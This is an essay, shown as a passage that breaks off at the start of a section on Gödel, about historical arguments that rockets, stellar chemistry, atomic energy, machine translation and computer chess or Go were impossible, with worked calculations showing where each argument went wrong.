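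Seven years before Bickerton spoke, Goddard had published a calculation that a rocket weighing 602 pounds at launch could send one pound away from the Earth for good. His smokeless powders released only 970 to 1,240 calories a gram, less than Bickerton assumed for nitroglycerine. The rocket needs far more than ten pounds of fuel per pound of payload because most of the energy goes into the exhaust and into lifting unburned fuel.

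### The rocket equation

Suppose that a rocket has mass m, including its remaining fuel, and throws out a small mass of gas, dm, at speed c relative to itself. The gas gains momentum c dm backwards, so the rocket must gain the same amount forwards. If its speed rises by dv, then

m dv = c dm, so dv = c dm/m.

The same puff of gas therefore adds more speed as the rocket gets lighter. Adding up all the puffs, from the starting mass m₀ to the final mass m₁, gives

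v = c ln(m₀/m₁), or m₀/m₁ = e^(v/c).

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published this equation in 1903. In a paper reprinted in *Prelude to the Space Age*, he also calculated that a balloon large enough to fill 100,000 cubic metres at its highest point could lift a one-kilogram load only 27 kilometres. This showed that balloons would not work, so he looked for another method.

The exhaust speed c is in the exponent of the rocket equation, so a small increase in c greatly reduces the starting mass a rocket needs. The table shows the starting mass needed for each kilogram that reaches the escape speed of 11.2 kilometres a second, ignoring gravity and air resistance during the climb. The first two exhaust speeds are Goddard's measurements, and the others are typical of later engines.

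| Propellant | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Starting mass per kilogram (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Black powder in a ship's signal rocket | 0.314 | 3,000,000,000,000,000 |
| Smokeless powder in a steel chamber with a nozzle | 2.43 | 100 |
| Kerosene and liquid oxygen | 3.0 | 42 |
| Hydrogen and liquid oxygen | 4.5 | 12 |

The equation also gives the answer Bickerton should have reached. Kinetic energy grows as the square of speed, so an explosive with a tenth of the necessary energy could produce an exhaust moving at no more than 1/√10 of escape speed. The mass ratio is then e^√10, so on his own figures a perfect nitroglycerine rocket would need about 24 kilograms at the start for each kilogram that escaped.

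A real rocket needs more than the bare equation gives, because gravity pulls it back while the engine runs. At an effective exhaust speed of 7,000 feet a second, the equation gives about 190 pounds, while Goddard calculated 602. He also calculated that a rocket starting from a height of 15,000 feet would weigh 438 pounds at that exhaust speed, but 351,000 pounds at half of it.

Goddard's most extreme example was a rocket made from bundles of ordinary ship's rockets. To lift one pound to 232 miles, it would have to weigh more than the Earth. Goddard concluded that this showed "the impossibility of employing rockets of low efficiency", and recommended a better nozzle and a higher proportion of fuel. A reader who saw only the result might have concluded that reaching such a height was impossible.

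### Throwing away the empty tanks

By the rocket equation, a rocket burning kerosene and oxygen can bring one kilogram in 42 of its initial mass to escape speed, and that kilogram has to include the tanks and engines as well as any payload. If the tanks and engines make up a tenth of the fuelled rocket's weight, the rocket can reach only 3.0 × ln 10, or 6.9 kilometres a second, even with no payload. That is too slow to orbit the Earth, let alone escape it.

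This would prove that kerosene can never send anything to the Moon only if the rocket had to keep its empty tanks. Engineers avoid this by staging, which means putting a smaller rocket on top of a larger one and dropping the larger one when its fuel runs out. If three stages share the work equally, and a tenth of each stage's weight is still tanks and engines, each stage has to supply 3.73 kilometres a second. About 21% of the weight at the start of each burn then remains after the empty stage is dropped. After three burns this leaves 0.21 × 0.21 × 0.21, or a little over 0.9% of the take-off weight, so one tonne of payload needs a rocket of about 110 tonnes. With two stages it would need about 270 tonnes.

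Goddard had patented a two-stage rocket in 1914. The British Interplanetary Society's *The BIS Lunar Spaceship* describes a design for a staged Moon ship that enthusiasts in London had published by January 1939. The ship had six tiers, and each of the lowest five contained 168 rocket motors. Those five were to take the ship out of the Earth's gravity, and the sixth was to land on the Moon and take off again.

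### Campbell's million tons

In 1941, J. W. Campbell of the University of Alberta published a calculation in the *Philosophical Magazine* for a return trip to the Moon. According to Clarke, Campbell found that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off for every pound it brought back. Clarke put the real figure, with the fuels and engines of 1962, at very roughly one ton per pound.

Clarke found no fault with Campbell's mathematics but blamed two of his assumptions. Campbell had assumed a path that wasted a lot of energy, and an acceleration so low that the rocket used most of its fuel overcoming gravity near the Earth.

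The acceleration matters because the engine must hold the rocket up as well as speed it up. To climb vertically with acceleration a, a rocket needs its engine to supply a + g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This multiplies the speed the engine must deliver by 1 + g/a, which raises the mass ratio to that power. The kerosene rocket's ratio of 42 becomes about 270 if the rocket accelerates at 2g, 1,750 at g and 73,000 at half of g. These figures are somewhat too high because gravity weakens as the rocket climbs, but the required ratio still rises steeply as the acceleration falls.

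A modest error in speed can therefore produce a huge error in weight. A million tons per pound is a mass ratio of about e^21.5, while one ton per pound is about e^7.7. Campbell's exponent, v/c, was less than three times too large, but that was enough to make his answer a million times too large.

Even people who hoped for space travel thought the fuel problem was nearly unsolvable. Soon after World War II, Time's *Interplanetary Travel* reported an estimate that a 100-ton ship would need nearly 8,000 tons of petrol and liquid oxygen to leave the Earth. It concluded that pre-war energy sources could barely do this even in theory, and looked to atomic energy instead.

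The Apollo missions used chemical fuel throughout. The Saturn V rocket weighed about 2,900 tonnes at take-off and the capsule that came home about five, a ratio of roughly 600 to one. At Campbell's ratio, the same capsule would have needed a rocket of more than ten billion tonnes. Apollo's engineers saved weight by having the ship coast most of the way between short engine burns, leaving the fuel for the journey home in orbit around the Moon while two astronauts went down to the surface, and using the Earth's atmosphere to slow the capsule on its return.

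### Lindemann and the V-2

In 1943 British intelligence was trying to find out whether Germany was building a long-range rocket at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. Frederick Lindemann, a physicist who had become Lord Cherwell and was Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, vehemently insisted that this was a scientific impossibility, as Phillips (2024), in *Eighty years ago this week German secret weapons embarrass the British government*, recounts. The military history site Weapons and Warfare gives his reasoning in steps:

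1. Such a rocket would need an enormous thrust to take off.
2. Only an enormous charge of solid fuel, inside a very large rocket, could supply it.
3. A very large rocket would need a conspicuous launcher, either a kind of gun or a large ramp.
4. Nobody had found such a launcher.
5. Therefore the rocket did not exist.

The second step assumes solid fuel, which makes a large rocket heavy because the fuel burns inside the case that holds it, and the whole case must withstand the pressure. In a liquid-fuelled rocket, pumps can feed a small, strong engine from large tanks with thin walls. Powder made up only about a fifth of the weight of the ordinary rockets Goddard tested, whereas the V-2 was more than two-thirds propellant.

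Another account on Weapons and Warfare says that everyone involved in the June 1943 debate, not only Lindemann, at first assumed the rocket would use solid fuel, because it was what they knew. British engineers had chosen solid fuel for their own anti-aircraft rockets. The *Thomas Hawksley Lecture* on those weapons explains that a rocket aimed at an aeroplane has to burn quickly to reach its target as soon as possible. A long-range rocket does not need to burn that quickly.

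German secrecy also misled the British. The German Army had its own rocket staff and workshops, and Dornberger writes in *The German V-2* (1963) that hardly anyone in the world knew of the work at Peenemünde before the spring of 1943. But liquid fuel was no secret. Goddard had flown a rocket on petrol and liquid oxygen in 1926. He explained in *Liquid-propellant Rocket Development* (1936) that liquids contained several times the energy of powders and did not need such heavy combustion chambers. Lindemann's mistake was therefore what Clarke called a failure of nerve.

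The same paper undermined the third step. In 1932 Goddard had flown a rocket with a gyroscope that steered it by pushing vanes into the exhaust. A rocket with this kind of control can lift off slowly without a ramp to keep it straight. The V-2 also had vanes in its exhaust, and it took off from a small portable stand.

Duncan Sandys, the minister in charge of the investigation, believed in the rocket but also got the fuel wrong. Sandys (1943), in *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development*, called a range of 200 miles "by no means impossible" if the Germans had a new fuel with a very high energy content. They did not need one. According to Perring (2019), in *The German V2 Rocket Bomb*, the V-2 burned alcohol, mixed with some water, in liquid oxygen. Its exhaust left at about 2 kilometres a second near the ground, slower than Goddard's smokeless powder.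 The rocket weighed about 12.5 tonnes at launch and 4 when its tanks were empty, so the equation gives

v = 2.0 × ln(12.5/4) ≈ 2.3 kilometres a second.

Gravity and air resistance took away nearly a third of this. The remaining 1.6 kilometres a second was enough to carry the warhead about 200 miles.

Lindemann had better grounds for doubting the estimated size of the warhead, which Phillips says was the centre of the argument. *Lost In Space*, an article on the British response, calls the official estimates alarmist and says they gravely worried the Home Secretary. The real warhead, with its case, weighed about 2,150 pounds, just under a ton.

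On the evening of 7 September 1944, with Allied armies overrunning the launch sites in northern France, Sandys announced that the Battle of London was over. The first V-2 to hit the city fell on Chiswick the next day and killed three people. The government at first blamed a gas main.

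## Arguments from missing knowledge: the stars and nuclear energy

Newcomb and Lindemann could have found most of the facts they needed in print. People who said we would never learn what the stars are made of, or who doubted that atoms could supply useful energy, had a better excuse, because some of the facts they needed had not been discovered yet.

### Reading the stars

Auguste Comte, in *Cours de philosophie positive* (1835), tried to fix the limits of astronomy before he described it. His argument about the stars runs as follows:

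1. Sight is the only human sense that reaches the stars.
2. Sight can reveal their shapes, distances, sizes and movements.
3. To find out what something is made of, people need some other kind of examination.
4. Therefore nobody can ever learn the chemical composition of a star.

Comte's prediction covered future instruments as well as those of his day. In the translation printed in the American Institute of Physics' *Comte's Bad Prediction*, he wrote of the stars that we shall "never be able by any means to study their chemical composition". He thought we could never learn their true temperatures either.

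The mistake is in the third step. Chemists at the time identified a substance by heating it, dissolving it and mixing it with others, so Comte assumed they would need a sample.

In 1859 and 1860, the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff and the chemist Robert Bunsen showed in Heidelberg that chemical elements could be identified from light alone. A prism spreads light into a spectrum, ordered by wavelength. A hot, thin gas glows only at certain wavelengths, which show up as bright lines, and each element has its own set. When the same gas lies in front of something hotter and brighter, it absorbs those wavelengths and leaves dark lines in the same places.

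The optician Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in sunlight more than forty years earlier. Two of them, close together in the yellow, lie exactly where sodium produces bright ones. Kirchhoff passed strong sunlight through a flame containing salt and saw the two dark lines grow darker, because sodium in the flame was absorbing more of the light. He concluded that the Sun's atmosphere contains sodium. Within a few years astronomers were identifying elements in other stars, and they later learned to work out a star's temperature from its spectrum. In 1868 they found a line in the Sun's spectrum that matched no known element. They called the new element helium, and a chemist first isolated it on Earth 27 years later.

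Clarke used Comte as his example of a failure of imagination, but some of the evidence against Comte's claim was already available. In the 1820s John Herschel and William Talbot had studied the spectra of flames coloured by different salts. Fraunhofer had also noticed that the dark lines in some stars' spectra differ from those in the Sun's. In the year Comte's book came out, Charles Wheatstone reported that he could tell metals apart by the bright lines in the spectra of their sparks. Comte could not have known how to analyse a star, but he had reason to think it might be possible.

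Comte did not follow his own rule for questions about the stars. He wrote that astronomers will eventually answer any question that sight can settle, and should give up any that needs another kind of examination. When it is unclear which kind a question is, they should suspend judgement until knowledge advances, a habit he called useful and unfortunately rare. He even warned that people who know a little mathematics will accept that astronomers can measure the distance to the Sun but deny that they can weigh it. It was unclear whether sight could reveal what stars are made of, but Comte treated the question as clearly unanswerable. As the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, points out, spectroscopy is itself a kind of visual observation. Comte was right that astronomers would have to rely on light, but he underestimated how much they could learn from it.

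### Moonshine

Physicists knew early in the twentieth century that atoms hold an enormous amount of energy. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, trace the discussion from 1900. Ernest Rutherford wrote in 1904 that anyone who could control how fast radioactive elements break up would get a great deal of energy from a little matter. In 1922 the chemist Francis Aston told the British Association that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back at full speed. Neither Rutherford nor Aston knew how to release this energy.

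On 11 September 1933 Rutherford told a meeting of the same association that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine", according to a report in *The Times* quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011). He was discussing an experiment from his own laboratory, where John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had fired accelerated protons (hydrogen nuclei) at lithium the year before. A proton that hit a lithium nucleus split it into two helium nuclei, which flew apart with about seventy times the proton's energy.

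The trouble was that nearly all the protons missed. At the energy of the early experiments, only about one in a billion split a nucleus. For each unit of energy they got back, Cockcroft and Walton therefore had to put about

1,000,000,000 / 70 ≈ 14 million

units into the beam. A more efficient accelerator would not have helped much, because the loss happens in the target. Lithium nuclei are tiny and repel protons, since both have a positive charge, and the protons waste their energy on the electrons around the nuclei. Rutherford was right about this process, and nobody has since made a power station out of it.

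He also seems to have limited his claim to what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge", in the wording that Badash and colleagues quote. The Ashburton Guardian's *SPLITTING THE ATOM* (1933), a short wire report printed in his native New Zealand, left out this qualification and told readers that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. Many physicists shared his view, and Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* lists Niels Bohr, Robert Millikan, Isidor Rabi and Albert Einstein among them.

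Historians disagree about what Rutherford really thought. Badash and colleagues suggest that wild newspaper stories about boundless energy had irritated him. John Jenkin, whose paper Backreaction summarises, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might one day release the energy and deliberately played down the prospect to delay a terrible weapon. Rutherford did worry about such a weapon, and in 1916 he said publicly that he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy until people had learned to live in peace. But he privately told an old friend that he slept soundly, because if atomic disintegration "had been feasible it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". He apparently wrote this well before the discovery of the neutron in 1932, so it does not refute Jenkin, but it makes simple disbelief the more likely explanation for most of his career.

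The remark about the ancient planet is a separate impossibility argument, and an unexpected discovery showed that it was wrong. In 1972 French scientists found that a chain reaction had run in a uranium deposit at Oklo, in Gabon, about two billion years ago without blowing up the planet.

### The chain reaction

Rutherford assumed in his calculation that the experimenter has to supply the energy for every particle that hits a nucleus. Thirty years earlier, Frederick Soddy, who had worked with him in Montreal, had noted that radioactivity differs from a chemical explosion in that one atom breaking up does not set off the next.

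Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany for London, thought of a way around this in the autumn of 1933, after reading what Rutherford had said. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. Szilard reasoned that if some element released two neutrons when it absorbed one, those two could release four, and the experimenter would have to supply only the first.

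Whether this works depends on the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of new splittings that each splitting causes. If N₀ nuclei split at the start, the number that split n generations later is

N = N₀ × kⁿ.

After 80 generations, a thousand splittings fall to less than one if k is 0.9 and grow to about two million if k is 1.1. If k is exactly 1, the reaction continues at a steady rate, as in a power station.

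In a bomb k is much higher. Suppose it is 2, and that the reaction starts with a single splitting. Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, gives the first steps in an interview on Web of Stories: about a thousand after ten doublings and a million after twenty. After eighty, the number is

2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴.

An atom of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that splits most easily, has a mass of 235 units, and 235 grams contain 6.02 × 10²³ atoms. Half a kilogram therefore contains

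(500 / 235) × 6.02 × 10²³ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ atoms,

which is nearly the same number. Each generation takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, so the whole process is over in about a millionth of a second. It releases as much energy as some 9,000 tons of TNT, and 99.9% of it comes from the last ten generations.

Szilard had the right idea in 1933 but knew of no element that would make it work. He applied for a patent in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. The patent proposed reactions in beryllium and carbon that relied on particles made of several neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed. Leading British physicists thought the scheme unworkable, and Weart says in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that they were right about the mechanisms Szilard was then considering. Szilard tried beryllium and then indium, and neither worked. On 21 December 1938 he wrote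 to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were writing up an experiment in which they had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element with little more than half uranium's weight. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch, both refugees from the Nazis, realised that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Bohr brought the news to New York on 16 January 1939, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts. Szilard cabled London to cancel his letter.

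Physicists could have found fission sooner. The physicist Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons in Rome in 1934 and split it without realising. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone took her seriously.

### Fermi's ten per cent

After the news of fission, Szilard wanted physicists to keep any work on a chain reaction secret from Germany, and he asked Rabi, a colleague of Fermi's at Columbia University, to tell Fermi this. In *America 1938 through November 1940*, Szilard recalls that Fermi answered "Nuts". When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said there was a remote possibility that splitting uranium released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we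 may die of it.

Szilard had a physical reason for putting the odds higher. Heavy nuclei need more neutrons for each proton than lighter ones do. A uranium-235 nucleus that has just absorbed a neutron contains 92 protons and 144 neutrons. If it splits into barium (56 protons) and krypton (36 protons), ordinary stable nuclei of those two elements together have about 130 neutrons. That leaves around 14 extra neutrons, and Szilard expected some of them to fly out.

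The argument was good but incomplete. Instead of releasing its excess neutrons, a nucleus can turn them into protons one at a time through radioactive beta decay. Nobody could predict from theory how many of the 14 excess neutrons would be released and how many would become protons.

Szilard and Walter Zinn settled the main question, whether uranium nuclei release neutrons when they split, on 3 March 1939. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend to rent a gram of radium, and put it inside a block of beryllium, which gave off slow neutrons. He and Zinn exposed uranium to these and, in a single afternoon, detected fast neutrons, which could only have come from the splitting nuclei. Fermi's group and another in Paris independently found the same thing at about that time.

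This still did not prove that a chain reaction was possible. A neutron can escape from the uranium altogether, or an impurity can absorb it, or a uranium nucleus can absorb it without splitting, as Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the official American report on the bomb, explains. If each splitting releases ν neutrons and a share p of them go on to split another nucleus, then

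k = ν × p.

The Columbia physicists estimated that each fission released about 2 neutrons (ν), so more than half of the neutrons had to cause another fission. Weart says this made a chain reaction look only barely possible. The true figure is about 2.5, which lowers the necessary share to 40%.

One of the losses depends on size, through the square–cube law that had misled Newcomb. Neutrons appear throughout the volume of a lump of uranium but escape through its surface, so a bigger lump loses a smaller share. Making the lump bigger does not remove the losses from impurities and unproductive absorption. According to Atomic Archive's *Bohr's Trip to America*, physicists who began measuring k in July 1941 still did not know whether they could get it above 1. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago reached a k of about 1.0006 with a large pile of graphite and natural uranium. Anderson, in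 *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*, credits Szilard with inventing the chain reaction and Fermi with building it.

### A country for a factory

Bohr had a different objection, about the bomb. He and the American physicist John Wheeler worked out in 1939 that slow neutrons split uranium-235, as The Danish Peace Academy describes. This isotope, or variety of the element, makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. A lump of natural uranium will therefore not explode, however large it is.

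To make a bomb, someone would have to separate the two uranium isotopes. They behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in weight by little more than one per cent. In 1939 nobody had separated more than minute amounts. Bohr's objection was about the resources needed. He thought separating enough for a bomb would take the industry of a whole country, and he did not expect anyone to commit that much.

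Szilard recalls that no experiment on a chain reaction was under way in the United States between June 1939 and April 1940. In October 1939, a committee appointed by President Roosevelt promised $6,000 for graphite. The committee's chairman later dissolved a group of scientific advisers that included Szilard and Fermi, because he feared a congressional investigation if the government spent half a million dollars on something that turned out to be impossible.

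The United States spent $2.2 billion at 37 installations, according to *The Committee on Uranium, 1939*, and at its peak the project employed about 125,000 people. When Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and heard about the separation plants in Tennessee and the reactors in Washington State, the project seemed to him "completely fantastic", The New York Review of Books reports. He had been nearly right about the scale but wrong about what a government at war would pay for. The project cost less than one per cent of what the country spent on the war, so it did not take the whole of American industry, but no government would have considered it in peacetime.

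The project also went ahead partly because of a mistake that made a bomb look easier to build than it was. In the spring of 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, calculated that 600 grams of pure uranium-235 could sustain an explosive reaction. A bare sphere actually needs around 50 kilograms. Their figure made it seem that one factory could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb, and the British government began to take the idea seriously.

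In the same months Louis Turner of Princeton saw a way to avoid separating isotopes. Uranium-238 that absorbs a neutron in a reactor turns into plutonium, which also splits and which chemists can extract because it is a different element. Szilard admitted that neither he nor Fermi had thought of it. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki used plutonium. In the spring of 1939, Joliot's group in Paris, Bohr and Fermi had all doubted that anyone would build a bomb for many years. Weart says they were entirely correct about the bombs people then imagined, which would have used tons of natural uranium.

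### When pessimism is reasonable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and the risks of AI, is much harder on Fermi in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013). He argues that Fermi had no physical reason to put the chance of a chain reaction as low as ten per cent. In his view, a chain reaction was the natural thing to expect from what physicists already knew, and its impossibility would have been a new fact of physics. He suspects that Fermi was playing the part of the solemn doubter and made the number up.

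One outcome cannot show whether Fermi's 10 percent estimate was reasonable. If he had made ten such estimates and been perfectly calibrated, we would expect about one of the ten events to happen. Yudkowsky's test does not work well here either, because nobody had yet measured how many neutrons fission releases, and either answer would have been a new fact of physics.

Other people put these objections to Yudkowsky and added one about uranium-235. It is the only material found in nature in useful amounts that can sustain a chain reaction, and it has survived since the Earth formed only because its half-life is 700 million years. If the half-life were much shorter, almost none would be left. Physicists could still have discovered fission, but they would have had nothing to build a reactor with. Yudkowsky then conceded that an estimate of ten per cent might have been fair if every practical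 route depended on this one isotope.

The importance of uranium-235 helps justify the figure of ten per cent, but it says less for Fermi's judgment, because hardly anyone suspected it when he gave the figure. Ten per cent was too low as the chance that any neutrons would come out, since Szilard's argument was already available. A working reactor or bomb required several more things to go right, so a low figure was reasonable for that. Fermi also took the possibility more seriously than the anecdote suggests, because he was already planning an experiment to look for the neutrons.

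Yudkowsky could think of only one other case in which a scientist was wrongly pessimistic without contradicting known laws or evidence, and he had doubts about that one. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years. He assumed that its heat came from gravity pulling matter together and compressing it, which could have lasted longer than any known chemical fuel. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old and runs on the fusion of hydrogen into helium, which Arthur Eddington proposed as the likely source in 1920. Geologists had evidence that the Earth was older than Kelvin's figure allowed, so he had some warning that a premise was wrong. But he stated that premise openly, writing that his conclusion would hold unless there were some source of heat still unknown.

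Rutherford limited his claim to "present knowledge", while Comte's "by any means" also ruled out methods not yet discovered. A qualification like Rutherford's is easy to add, and later readers can see from it which discovery would change the answer. Szilard only had to look for a reaction that supplied its own neutrons, without showing that Rutherford had miscalculated.

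## Arguments that a task needs a human mind: translation, games and mathematics

People translate books, play chess and prove theorems, so these tasks are physically possible. Those who doubted that machines would ever do them argued that each depends on something only a human mind has, such as knowledge of the world, intuition or insight.

### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher, was one of the first people to work full time on machine translation, and he organised the field's first conference in 1952. His paper *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) argued that the field's main goal could not be achieved. The argument relies on the sentence "The box was in the pen", which comes from a very short story about a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finds it.

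A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for a small child, and many languages use different words for the two. Every reader picks the playpen without thinking. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do so here. He reasoned as follows:

1. To choose the right meaning, a translator has to know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen.
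2. Other sentences depend on other facts, and the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite.
3. A machine could have this knowledge only if people supplied it with a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary.
4. That idea is "utterly chimerical".
5. Therefore no machine can translate as well as a good human translator without human help.

Lardner had used the same adjective for the steam voyage to New York, but Bar-Hillel had thought about his problem more carefully. He pointed out that people don't memorise most of what they know. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, and works this out only when it matters. He allowed that a machine might draw such inferences, but nobody had a serious proposal for making it draw the right ones at the right moment.

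The first two steps are sound, but the third depends on the unstated premise that a machine can get knowledge of the world only if people enter it by hand. Bar-Hillel was right about how hard that would be. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc to write down common-sense knowledge for computers. Over the following decades his team entered millions of facts and rules without producing anything like a general translator.

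Machines got the knowledge from text instead. Engineers at IBM made a start in the late 1980s. To translate a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e with the largest value of

P(e) × P(f | e).

P(e) is the probability that e occurs in English, and P(f | e) is the probability that a translator would render e as f. The program estimated both from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which are published in English and French. Its developers gave it no facts about the world. Modern language models take this approach much further. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors in predicting the next word across an enormous quantity of text. Toy boxes, playpens and fountain pens are written about in different contexts, so a model that predicts sentences about them well has learned something about which objects go inside which.

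Bar-Hillel had considered statistics and thought little of them. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the survey to which he attached the demonstration, includes a critique of "the Overestimation of Statistics". He had good reason to be unimpressed, given the computers of 1960 and how few texts were machine-readable.

The Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque later built a test from sentences that pose the same difficulty. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the word "it" refers to the trophy, but replacing "big" with "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. A French translator has to decide which is meant, because the two nouns differ in gender. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan and colleagues) reports that by 2019 several systems built on language models had scored above 90% on such sentences, where guessing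 would give 50%.

### Translation now

Bar-Hillel (1962) broadened his forecast, writing that the quality of fully autonomous translation, even of scientific texts alone, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". This proved wrong for everyday and technical prose in the major languages. *WMT24++* (Deutsch et al., 2025) compared commercial translation services with general-purpose language models on texts in 55 languages, and the language models scored best in all 55. Software produced the scores, which is a weaker test than human judgement.

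Kocmi and colleagues deliberately chose difficult passages for the 2025 competition of the Conference on Machine Translation, and professional annotators still found errors in the translations (their report is subtitled *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*). In *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, Zhang, Zhao and Eger found that even recent models translated literature more literally than people and with less variety. Models also do worse in the many languages that have little written text to learn from, and they sometimes leave out a phrase or invent one. Machines have therefore not reached Bar-Hillel's full goal for every kind of text, but the obstacle he named is no longer the reason.

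His practical advice was better than his forecast. He wanted researchers to give up on full automation and build systems that split the work between people and machines, which he expected to become commercial soon. They took longer than he expected, but many professional translators now spend much of their time correcting machine drafts.

### A champion within ten years

Some optimistic predictions also failed. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two American pioneers of artificial intelligence, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years "unless the rules bar it from competition" (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem in the same period. When a professor asked for a citation, Simon (1998) replied that the occasion was a meeting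 of operations researchers and urged him to read the whole article for the reasons.

Simon and Newell were then writing a chess program with Cliff Shaw. They wanted it to imitate the way human grandmasters play, and it took more than an hour per move, according to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such forecasts in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He argued that a good player first senses which part of the board matters and then calculates, whereas a program can only calculate, and the number of possible continuations quickly becomes unmanageable. He added that no program could yet play even amateur chess, which was nearly true at the time. In 1967 a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT beat Dreyfus. Dreyfus protested that he had described the programs of the day and had never said that a computer could not play chess.

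His point about numbers was correct. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking ten moves ahead, counting both sides, means considering

35¹⁰ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁵

lines of play. Programmers found that they could skip most of these. Once a program has found a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it can ignore all the other replies to that move. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* credits Newell and Simon with inventing this method, called alpha–beta search, and names three others who came up with it independently. If the program happens to look at the best moves first, the number falls to about

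2 × 35⁵ ≈ 105 million,

and the answer is exactly the same. Deep Blue, the machine IBM built for chess, could examine up to 200 million positions a second. At that rate the full search would take about 160 days and the shortened one about half a second. Real programs fall somewhere in between, because they cannot always guess the best move first.

Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, forty years after the forecast. Simon and Newell predicted the outcome correctly but underestimated the time by a factor of four. Dreyfus was right about the 1960s but wrong about what strong play requires. Deep Blue could not pick out which part of the board mattered, except through the rules its engineers and their grandmaster advisers had given it for scoring a position. It compensated by calculating far more than any person could.

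A sceptic who put a time limit on his claim did better. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet the computer scientist John McCarthy that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978, but a computer beat him easily in 1989.

The optimists agreed with Dreyfus, more than either side admitted, that playing chess well required something like human intelligence. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought the programs that could would be "programs of general intelligence", which might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess.

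### A hundred years for Go

After Kasparov's defeat, people who wanted a harder test turned to Go, in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* in July 1997 that it might be a hundred years, or even longer, before a computer beat humans at Go. At the time, a bright beginner could beat the best programs after a few months of practice.

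The pessimism had two causes. A Go player has around 250 possible moves on each turn, so a program looking ten moves ahead faces about 10²⁴ lines of play, or some two trillion even with the alpha–beta shortcut. Programmers also had no good way of scoring a position. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead, but Go masters judge by the pattern of the stones and often cannot explain their judgement.

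This second reason depended on the assumption that had misled Bar-Hillel. Programmers had failed to write down what a master knows, so it seemed that no program could have that knowledge. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, trained a neural network on some 30 million positions from human games until it could predict strong players' moves. The network improved by playing against versions of itself, and a second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. The resulting program, AlphaGo, used the first network to choose which moves to examine and the second to evaluate the resulting positions.

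In March 2016, 19 years after Hut's remark, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. In 2014, less than two years before the match, Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest earlier programs, had told *Wired* that such a win was perhaps ten years away, although he disliked making predictions. In the second game AlphaGo played a move that it calculated a human would choose about once in ten thousand times, and commentators at first took it for a mistake. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, was given the rules but no human games to imitate, and it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

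### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

The arguments about translation and games relied on how hard the tasks looked. Mathematics has an argument that begins with a theorem.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel studied formal systems, in which every proof starts from fixed axioms and follows rules a machine could apply. For any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, he constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation, then F cannot prove G, so G is true.

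The Oxford philosopher John Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), used this to argue that minds are not machines. Roger Penrose, a mathematician and physicist, developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline:

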